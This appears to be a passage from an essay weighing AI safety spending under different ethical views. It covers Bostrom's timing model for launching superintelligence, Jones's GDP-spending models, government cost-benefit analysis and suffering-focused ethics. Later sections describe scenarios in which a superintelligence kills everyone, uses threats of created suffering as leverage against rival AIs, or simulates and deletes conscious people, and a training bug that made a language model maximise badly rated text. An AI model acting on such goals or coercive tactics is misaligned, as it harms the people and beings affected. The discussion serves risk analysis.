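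The cost also depends on how much others have already spent. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the EA Forum, contains a guess that removing one percentage point of existential risk might cost $10 billion, which would save lives 20 times as cheaply as GiveWell's top charities. The next point might cost $100 billion or more, and would then save lives less than twice as cheaply. So on the person-affecting view, the ranking depends on the size of the risk and how much money it takes to reduce it. With 8 billion lives at stake, being wrong about the risk by a factor of fifty is more than enough to reverse the ranking, whereas a donor who counted 10²⁴ future lives could be wrong by a factor of a million and still prefer AI safety to bednets.

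Lewis's earlier estimate covers extinction risks of every kind. In 2018 the world had 7.6 billion people with an average of 32.5 years left, so extinction would have taken 247 billion years of life. He assumed a 1% risk over the century, spread evenly, and a project that spends $1 billion every year to remove 1% of that year's risk. On those assumptions, saving a year of life costs about $4,000. When he replaced the single figures with ranges, the mean cost was $9,200, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

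Lewis's $9,200 is far more than $310, even though he assumed ten times the risk, because his project costs $100 billion over the century, while Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion would remove the same share of the risk. If either cost is badly wrong, so is the price based on it. At $9,200, reducing extinction risk is a worse buy than the best global health programmes but a better one than extra healthcare spending in rich countries. Lewis thinks we should be suspicious if a cause usually defended by appeal to the far future also turned out to be the best one for people alive today. But he thinks the result matters to anyone unsure whether the person-affecting view is right, because they have more reason to fund the work if it is good on that view than if it is worthless.

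### Why speed matters again

All these figures assume that people alive today will have lifespans of the usual length, though Bostrom also considers in *Astronomical Waste* the possibility that they might not. He says that if nobody alive now will benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would cut about 40 years from each life. That would be a disaster roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease, and a person-affecting utilitarian should treat preventing it as one very important cause among several.

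But some people alive today might live long enough to benefit if medicine learned to stop ageing in time. Bostrom argues that technological forecasts have such a poor record that nobody should put the chance of this below about 1%. These people might live for billions of subjective years. A 1% chance of living one billion years gives an average of ten million years, compared with the 40 years that extinction would take away if ageing continued.

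More resources might not make these people much better off. He observes that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and it isn't obvious that people would soon have enough of those. If they would keep benefiting from more, the stakes are astronomical on the person-affecting view too.

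The two views lead to different advice about delay, however. On the total view, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. But everyone who matters on the person-affecting view would die during that delay, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age while they wait.

### Launch now or never

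Bostrom (2026) quantifies that choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He thinks Russian roulette is the wrong comparison because people who refuse to play survive, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

His simplest model has two outcomes. Either the superintelligence kills everyone at once, or it gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

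(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

The general version uses *m*₀ and *m*₁ for the yearly chance of dying before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ for the quality of life before and after. An immediate launch then beats never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. The result depends heavily on the assumption that ageing ends. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life and doesn't improve its quality, the limit falls to 33%. Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that people alive today can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he calls this only "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

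In the same model, lowering the risk by one percentage point without delaying the launch adds 14 years to the life expectancy of everyone alive, so safety work matters despite the 97% figure. That doesn't necessarily put AI safety ahead of bednets, because a child saved from malaria might also live to benefit from a successful launch. Counting very long lives raises the value of both and leaves their ranking by cost per life roughly unchanged. It makes a bigger difference to work that reduces risk by slowing AI down, because the delay itself then does great harm.

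### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching today and never launching. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, and asks when a launch would give people alive today the most expected years. If *p*₀ is the risk today and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, the best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

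or immediately, if that comes out negative.

Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year removes 5 percentage points of risk. About 2.5% of people die in that year, each of whom would have had an even chance of a very long life after a launch, so waiting loses about 1.25 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so it's worth waiting. Once the risk is down to about 19%, another year removes 1.9 points and loses about 2, so it's time to launch. The stopping point depends on the speed of progress, not on the starting risk. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that the formula favors launching at 69%.

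These are some of the optimal delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
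| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Models based on outcomes for humanity as a whole justify less risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that even a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### Discounting and caution

People may care less about years in the distant future, even their own. Discounting the future at 3% a year usually favours delaying the launch of superintelligence, because it reduces the value of the long life a successful launch could bring but barely reduces the weight given to an early death. If life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, discounting instead favours an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

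People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. He models this with a standard formula from economics, in which the value of a life of *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years is proportional to *x* to the power 0.74. The table shows how the optimal delay changes if the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

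| Assumptions | Risk now 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discount rate of 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

The changes can be much bigger when safety improves slowly. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the advice goes from launching now to waiting 29 years, then back to launching now, and finally to waiting 4.4 years.

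The risk aversion in these models is also mild. By the same formula, a person with 40 years left would accept a coin toss between immediate death and about 102 more years of life. Without discounting, this risk aversion lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%. Bostrom takes the formula's exponent from studies of how people value length of life, but no study could have tested choices between an ordinary lifespan and a thousand years.

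Bostrom's most detailed models separate the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready from a deliberate pause before its release. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can examine the real system, and to slow down once they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk today is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If developers could speed up the work, the best choice in the model would be to skip the five years and still pause for 1.3. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for example by driving the work into secret or military programmes.

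### Objections

Patients normally consent to surgery, and in *Full speed ahead!* Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but suggests that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts they would get it, because he thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, most people would not choose what is good for them according to the model, which relies on one theory of welfare.

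Other readers complain that the model leaves out what living people want for their children. Bostrom discusses this and argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because a grandmother might accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want to hurry for hers. His answer only covers relatives who are already alive. Many people also want humanity to continue after them, and even a person-affecting view can count that wish because the people who hold it exist now.

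Even a little concern for later generations can greatly lengthen the acceptable delay. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan for those generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the acceptable delay under Bostrom's basic formula rises from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to about 6%.

There are also objections about distribution. The model assumes everyone gets the 1,400 years, but the owners of a superintelligence might keep them for themselves. It also works with averages. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formulas could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, and one reader asked what follows if 97% of people die for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost anyone would call that monstrous, but in the simple model it scores the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies. It is arguably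 better than that gamble, since the survivors could carry on.

Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. In the paper, he argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

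Bostrom's more general defence is that the person-affecting view is only one part of a plausible ethics, and that he wanted to find out what it implies. He also says in the paper that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Haggstrom calls this disclaimer deniability, since Bostrom chose to publish the person-affecting half of the analysis and leave the impersonal half for later. The disclaimer describes the mathematics fairly, but most readers will take "swift to harbor" as advice, and that advice depends on leaving future generations out.

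The models also give little weight to other ways of living longer. Bostrom agrees that a breakthrough against ageing would make a long delay more attractive. He estimates that if the rate of age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, waiting 50 years would do less harm than waiting ten years does now. Readers objected that he never says how likely such a breakthrough is. He answered that progress has been slow, but that longevity research would be a good way to make waiting less harmful. A donor who cares only about people alive today, and who fears a hasty launch, could therefore reasonably fund research on ageing.

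## Self-interest and the value of one's own survival

Someone who holds the selfish view judges AI safety work only by how it benefits them. If an unfriendly superintelligence would kill everyone, it would kill them too, so they have a reason to want somebody to prevent it. The strength of that reason depends on how much they value their own survival. Economists have a standard way of measuring that value.

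### The price of a small risk

When governments regulate roads or pollution, they weigh safety against money using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

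Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that researchers get such figures either by asking people what they would pay or by watching what they do, such as whether they buy bike helmets and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the method to AI. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade or two. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country produces per person in a year (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the underlying studies usually deal with risks of around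 1 in 10,000, and few people could pay more than a year's income to avoid a risk a hundred times larger.

Jones offers Covid-19 as a check. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP as they cut back on economic activity to avoid it. If so, they should be willing to spend at least as much to avoid a larger risk from AI. Jones treats the comparison cautiously and concedes that there is little sign that 4% was the right amount. Covid-19 also differs from AI risk in that a person who stayed at home in 2020 lowered their own risk straight away, whatever the neighbours did.

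### Jones's model

The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, but money might remove only part of it. Jones therefore builds a model with a single period, ten years long in the main version. A typical person has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c*. At the end of the period AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. If people survive, they go on to a future worth *V*. The person chooses *x* to maximise

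*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V*,

where *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction they get from consuming *c*, and β discounts the future. They should keep spending until

*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × *V*.

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming a dollar less. The right side is how much that dollar lowers the risk, times the value of the future it protects.

If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the same condition can be written as

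*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01. He puts the risk at 1% and the value of a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so by his estimates people should spend at least 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

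In the full model, Jones assumes that half of the 1% risk can never be removed and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. In slides from August 2025, he describes this as a cut from 1% to 0.75%. On these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

The best share changes considerably when one input is changed at a time. With half the initial risk, it falls to 8.3%. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the best share is 7.2%. If that spending would remove four fifths, the best share is 12.5%, which is also below the baseline because less money is needed.

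Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, for instance, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

In a third of the runs the best amount was zero. That happens when

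*E* × *T* × *W* < 1,

where *E* is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, *T* is the number of years of spending, and *W* is what removing all of it would be worth, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending is a fifth as effective, the product drops to 0.6 and the first dollar is already a waste. It also drops below 1 if the initial risk is 0.1%, the figure that Greaves and MacAskill use for AI.

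### How much safety the money buys

Hardly any evidence supports the effectiveness figures. In slides from July 2025, Jones listed the evidence on effectiveness as an open question. The same slides show that the result is also 1.8% if spending is ten times as effective and the risk is one-tenth as large. Nothing known about AI rules out either pair of numbers.

The model's arithmetic also has a problem. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or $134,000 per person. In return, the risk falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. A selfish person would do better to spend nothing, so 15.8% can't be the best choice for them. The error seems to arise because the model uses ten years of spending to calculate the fall in risk, but only one year of lost consumption to calculate the cost. The slides from August 2025 have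 the same baseline.

Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect on the baseline as dividing the risk by ten. At a 1% risk, the best amount to spend is then zero, so the claim that a 1% risk is enough to justify very large budgets fails on Jones's baseline assumptions. A 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%. A reader who accepts those higher risks can still defend very large budgets, and the median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites were 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

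It is easier to judge a smaller sum, such as one billion dollars, which costs each American about $3. On Jones's baseline, the first billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 9 million, which is worth $1.10 to each of them. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, it lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, which is worth $100. The spending is therefore worth either a little over a third of its cost or more than 30 times its cost, depending on which guess about effectiveness is nearer the truth. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in the EA Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, reports an estimate of just over $100 million for the whole world in 2024, so spending could rise a long way before anyone had to decide about whole percentages of GDP. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, names a target of $100 billion, or a third of 1% of US GDP, which is lower than his model's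 baseline.

Even spending that is very good value for Americans may not be the best use of an altruist's money. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that the best charities save a life for about $5,000, so $10 million would save 2,000 people. On Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, the billion dollars saves 3,300 Americans on average, at about $300,000 each. That is a very good price by the standards of government agencies, but about 60 times what the best charities spend to save a life. AI safety comes close to the charities' cost per life only when the other 95% of humanity is counted too.

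### Why one selfish person gives nothing

Jones calls his baseline selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. But in his formula the risk depends on *N* × *x*, where *N* is the number of people who each spend *x*. The model therefore describes what selfish people would choose if they all had to spend the same amount, which is very different from what a selfish person would choose alone.

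If $100 of safety spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻¹², as estimated earlier, the cut in the donor's own risk is worth a thousandth of a cent at $10 million per life. To break even, donors would have to value their own lives at $100 trillion. A smoke alarm would reduce their risk of death more per dollar. Someone whose career did as much good as $10 million of spending would cut their own risk by 1 in 10 million, a benefit worth $1 to them.

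Safety from superintelligence is what economists call a public good. Nobody can keep it from people who haven't paid, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Billions of people share the benefit of a $100 donation, but the donor bears the whole cost. So a selfish person waits for others to pay, and if everyone is selfish, no one pays, even when everyone would be better off if they all did.

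The usual remedy is to make everyone pay. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a selfish American should gladly vote for a $3 tax that buys $100 of safety, though the same person would never donate the $3. But self-interest gives little reason to campaign for the tax, because a campaigner, like a donor, bears the whole burden and gets only a small share of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley say that although many people would benefit, "working for a safer world is in few people's self-interest". They expect the campaigning to be done by people who are willing to make sacrifices for others. That leaves altruists with an important job even if the policy serves everyone's interests.

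Self-interest can also support regulation, because companies that build AI create risks for people who have no share in the profits. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead while its rivals carry on. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, to fund safety research. He also sketches international controls like those on nuclear weapons.

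### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would fund

Shulman and Thornley ask how much the US government should spend, under its usual rules, to prevent catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. From these they calculate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

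They then estimate that a package of measures would cost at most $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would lower the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

1. At least five in nine people would die in the catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
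4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years brings this down to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package's benefits exceed its costs even if future generations are given no weight. With assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

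The 0.1 points is their own judgement. They defend it by asking the reader to picture many worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Most of the money goes on pandemics and only a small part on AI safety and governance, which they say might cost up to $10 billion. By their cautious method, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, which is a much easier test than the one for Jones's trillions.

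They recommend that longtermists ask governments only for this. Voters would throw out a government that gave full weight to future generations, because it would have to accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers to abandon slightly dangerous fields, build self-sufficient underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures.

Cost-benefit analysis leaves out measures that cost too much for the lives they save in the near term. It also excludes refuges, shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, because these would do almost nothing for most people alive now. Shulman and Thornley think little is lost by omitting such measures, because the best ones pass cost-benefit analysis and each measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and a 10% chance that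 an escape ends in an existential catastrophe, making the total risk 1%. Halving either chance first removes half a percentage point of risk, but only a quarter of a point if the other chance has already been halved. If Americans cared enough about the distant future to pay $5 each per year for refuges, that would provide $1.65 billion a year.

A person who accepts the astronomical-stakes argument has a different standard for what counts as a small risk. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, even a one-in-a-billion risk that the government leaves in place amounts to an expected loss of 10¹⁵ lives. Such a person can agree with Shulman and Thornley about what to ask of governments and still think that private donors should do much more to reduce the risk.

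### When self-interest favours haste

An AI that might kill you might also make you rich or cure your cancer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction those benefits would justify. He adds up everyone's welfare, but since everyone in the model faces the same odds and gets the same gains, the size of the population doesn't affect the answer. It also makes no difference whether there is a 10% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that a random 10% do. Many people think extinction would be far worse, but a selfish person has no reason to, because their own chance of dying is 10% either way.

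In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. A year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. The 1% risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained from growth, so people should keep using AI. As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume, and they should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

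How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, however rich people already are. They should use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as now, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With stronger risk aversion (2 on the economists' scale, where log utility is 1), satisfaction approaches a ceiling, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, it is already as bad at the start as losing 12% of consumption, so they should never begin.

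His second model has a single gamble at the outset. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| Risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 (log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Once people approach the ceiling, even unlimited wealth is worth little extra risk, but a longer life can justify more. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and the model assumes that people never tire of being alive. When someone accepts a risk of early death in exchange for a longer life, both the possible loss and the gain are years of life. This is also why far higher risks are acceptable in Bostrom's timing model, where lives are much longer.

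People with different incomes should disagree about how much risk to accept because, as Jones notes, the poor have more to gain from growth and less to lose. In the first model, with risk aversion of 2 and a 1% yearly risk, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a total risk of about 11%, while anyone who consumes more than about 1.6 times the average should accept none. This assumes that the growth reaches the poor, which a selfish owner of the technology would have no reason to ensure.

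These limits come from comparing risky AI with no AI at all, so they don't show that a 29% risk is worth taking if a few years of safety work could cut it to 10%. Jones says it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling and apply the limits only then. Until then, even someone eager for a longer life would want the work to continue, provided somebody else paid for it.

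## Views that give priority to preventing suffering

Some altruists accept Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10²⁴ future lives but worry about what those lives would be like. If just one in a million were full of agony, that would be 10¹⁸ lives, roughly ten million times the number of people who have ever lived. These altruists care about the far future mainly because they want to prevent such suffering. Adding happy lives matters much less to them, or not at all.

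### How much weight suffering gets

Under strict negative utilitarianism, people should minimise suffering, and happiness has no weight of its own. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) finds this appealing because he thinks nothing is positively good for anyone. When he examines his best moments, such as major accomplishments, he finds mostly relief. On this view, which resembles ideas in Epicurus and Schopenhauer, what people call pleasure is freedom from pain and worry. Knutsson admits he has little to say to people who insist they have felt real joy, except that they and he classify experiences differently.

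A less extreme position holds that happiness can make up for ordinary suffering but not for suffering beyond some point. The EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism* entry calls this lexical threshold negative utilitarianism. Cases like torture make it appealing, because many people doubt that any number of mild headaches could together be worse than torture.

The forum post *Against negative utilitarianism* objects that pain comes in degrees. Scalding water causes terrible pain, but the pain shrinks to slight discomfort as the water gradually cools. At some point, a tiny drop in temperature would have to turn suffering that no happiness can outweigh into suffering that some happiness can outweigh. The post quotes Knutsson's reply that happiness may count for less and less as it accumulates. If its total value has a ceiling, enough pain of any kind can outweigh it, so no single temperature has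 to mark such a sharp change.

The mildest views give suffering extra weight. One reason is prioritarianism, the idea that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The amount of extra weight can determine whether a future counts as good or bad. Suppose 99% of a future population is happy and 1% suffers just as intensely. On the total view, this future is a great success, and it remains one if suffering gets ten times the weight of happiness (99 against 10). At a hundred times the weight (99 against 100), it is slightly worse than an empty universe. These figures mean little without a way to measure happiness against suffering, and neither has a natural unit.

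Lukas Gloor, who has written about what such views imply for altruists, calls a view "downside-focused" if in practice it gives priority to making bad futures less likely over making good ones more likely. Strict and threshold views are usually downside-focused, as are versions of the person-affecting view on which miserable lives count against a future but happy ones don't count in its favour.

### Can enough happiness make up for torture?

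Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives the threshold view from premises that many people find plausible. The two main ones are:

1. Some number of lives of unrelieved agony, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
2. However many good lives a future adds, enough lives that are not worth living would outweigh them, even if each is only slightly bad.

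Suppose one life of agony were no worse than some number of slightly bad lives, say a million. Ten billion lives of agony would then be no worse than ten billion times a million slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. So a single life of agony is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. By the second premise, enough slightly bad lives outweigh any given number of blissful ones. One life of agony is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the blissful lives too.

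The argument also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that these rankings are consistent, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Mogensen finds that giving up the first assumption doesn't help much, because it still follows that some fixed number of agonised lives outweighs any amount of bliss. If that number is ten billion, it is only one in 100 trillion of the expected 10²⁴ lives.

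Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion. Supporters of the total view avoid it by rejecting the first premise, because they think enough slightly bad lives are worse than any fixed amount of agony. Others can reject the second premise by holding that the best lives contain something, such as autonomy or meaning, that no amount of trivial misery can outweigh. Both replies are hard to accept, though perhaps no harder than the idea that one terrible life could outweigh a galaxy of excellent ones.

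Some defenders of the threshold view appeal to stories like Ursula Le Guin's about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a cellar. Mogensen thinks readers recoil because the citizens use the child for their own benefit. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that she lives in a far-off country and the city does not depend on her suffering, but rescuing her would destroy its happiness.

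### The empty world

If only suffering counts, a painless end to all sentient life seems the best possible outcome, since it leaves no one to suffer. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection against his own theory in 1955, and R. N. Smart made it in English in 1958. Many philosophers treat it as decisive.

Knutsson answers that the total view has a similar problem. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with slightly happier beings, the total view implies that they should, even if the world were already a paradise. He finds this worse, because killing to prevent harm is generally easier to justify than killing to create extra happiness. This is a good answer to supporters of the total view, but others can reject both theories. Knutsson also gives practical reasons why a negative utilitarian might not want to end all life. Sentient beings could evolve again,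 for example, and people with unusual values achieve more when they compromise with others.

In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) tries to remove the problem by basing negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain. The threshold view is already less vulnerable to it. Mogensen points out that this view ranks outcomes without specifying how anyone should act, so its supporters can still hold that killing is wrong. They can also set the threshold so high that perhaps nobody will ever suffer that much. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point by point critique of why I'm not a negative utilitarian*, Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist place themselves in the "negative utilitarian family". Knutsson, however, lists both among the philosophers who have raised the objection against the strict version.

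### Where the suffering could come from

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) counts a danger as an s-risk only if it could bring severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering on Earth so far. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by source, following Tobias Baumann.

Incidental suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal. Farming makes animals suffer even though farmers don't aim to hurt them, and the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. The digital workforce of a superintelligence could suffer for a similar reason. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour. If programs can suffer, and pain also turned out to be the most efficient way to guide them, an AI indifferent to suffering would use it.

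Agential suffering is suffering that someone causes on purpose. A sadistic dictator with advanced technology could cause it, but it doesn't require cruelty. If two AI systems compete for resources and one cares about the welfare of sentient beings, the other could create suffering minds, or threaten to, until its rival gives way.

Natural suffering is suffering that no agent causes, as when wild animals starve or die of disease. Billions of planets in the Milky Way may be able to support life. If some of them have animals like those on Earth, a superintelligence that cared only about humans might find those animals and leave them to suffer, even though it could stop their suffering.

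Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence might be the best protection against many causes of large-scale suffering. Competition is one of the main dangers. If anxious digital workers were more productive than happy ones, firms that used them would drive out firms that didn't, even if everyone would prefer a world without such workers. Technology could also give cruel people far more victims, for instance in games full of characters who can suffer. A superintelligence with good values and no rivals could prevent all this, but an equally powerful one with the wrong goals would make things worse. It might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, study them and then delete them, and nobody could intervene.

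### How likely it is

There is no direct evidence that suffering on this scale will ever occur, as DiGiovanni acknowledges, and he thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction. Sotala and Gloor put the probability of s-risks on a level with that of extinction. The disagreement is partly about what counts. Sotala and Gloor distinguish three grades of bad future:

- A small fraction of a huge population suffers terribly.
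- Unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time.
- Unhappy lives outnumber happy ones over the whole of history.

A galaxy in which one life in a million is hellish would fall into the first grade, and it is hard to be confident that a galaxy-wide civilisation would avoid that. The third grade requires things to go wrong almost everywhere and never recover, and there is much less reason to expect this.

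Optimists point out that many people try to make the future good and hardly anyone tries to make it bad. Sotala and Gloor discuss Carl Shulman's more precise version of this argument. Advanced civilisations might use some of their energy to produce as much pleasure as possible, or as much suffering. If both took the same amount of energy to produce, even a slight preference for pleasure would leave more pleasure than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor also cite West, who argues that people are "not evil, just lazy", and would give up factory farming if growing meat from cells became cheaper.

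West concedes that the same pursuit of efficiency could still lead to great suffering, for instance in games filled with sentient characters. Such suffering can occur without anyone wanting it. Shulman's argument is stronger, but it concerns the balance between pleasure and suffering. It gives supporters of the total view good reason for hope, but happiness elsewhere won't reassure someone who gives priority to preventing suffering.

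### Different advice about extinction

Preventing the worst futures may reduce suffering far more than improving ordinary ones, an argument that DiGiovanni takes from Gloor. Two possible futures, each with a 10% chance, illustrate it. In the first, humanity stays on Earth with as much suffering as now, which counts as one unit. In the second, suffering spreads through space until there is a billion times as much. Turning every Earthbound future into a paradise would remove 0.1 units on average, while lowering the chance of the second future by one percentage point would remove ten million. This reasoning has the same form as Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk, and it depends just as heavily on the assumed numbers.

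Views that give priority to preventing suffering differ most from the total view in their advice about extinction. On the total view, extinction would destroy nearly everything of value. On a strict or threshold view, an empty future contains no suffering, so preventing extinction by an asteroid or a pandemic has no astronomical benefit. It could even do harm, because survivors might settle space and spread suffering there. The people who would die still matter, and a more stable world might handle AI more carefully, so downside-focused altruists don't have to oppose such work, but they have little reason to put it first.

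Knutsson notes that an AI that killed everyone might go on to create many more sentient beings in space. This gives people who put suffering first a reason to prevent an AI takeover that they don't have for preventing pandemics. In Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, AI safety ranked above pandemic preparedness mainly because of doubtful assumptions about cost. People who put suffering first can rank AI safety higher whatever the two programmes cost, provided the work makes suffering less likely.

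### Alignment that almost works

Some alignment work might make suffering caused by AI more likely. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might cause suffering as a side effect but wouldn't aim for it. An AI with nearly human values is more dangerous because it would have some representation of what people find good and bad, and a small mistake could make it pursue the bad. DiGiovanni calls this a near miss and gives a harmless example. In work published in 2019, OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made the model produce as much of that text as it could.

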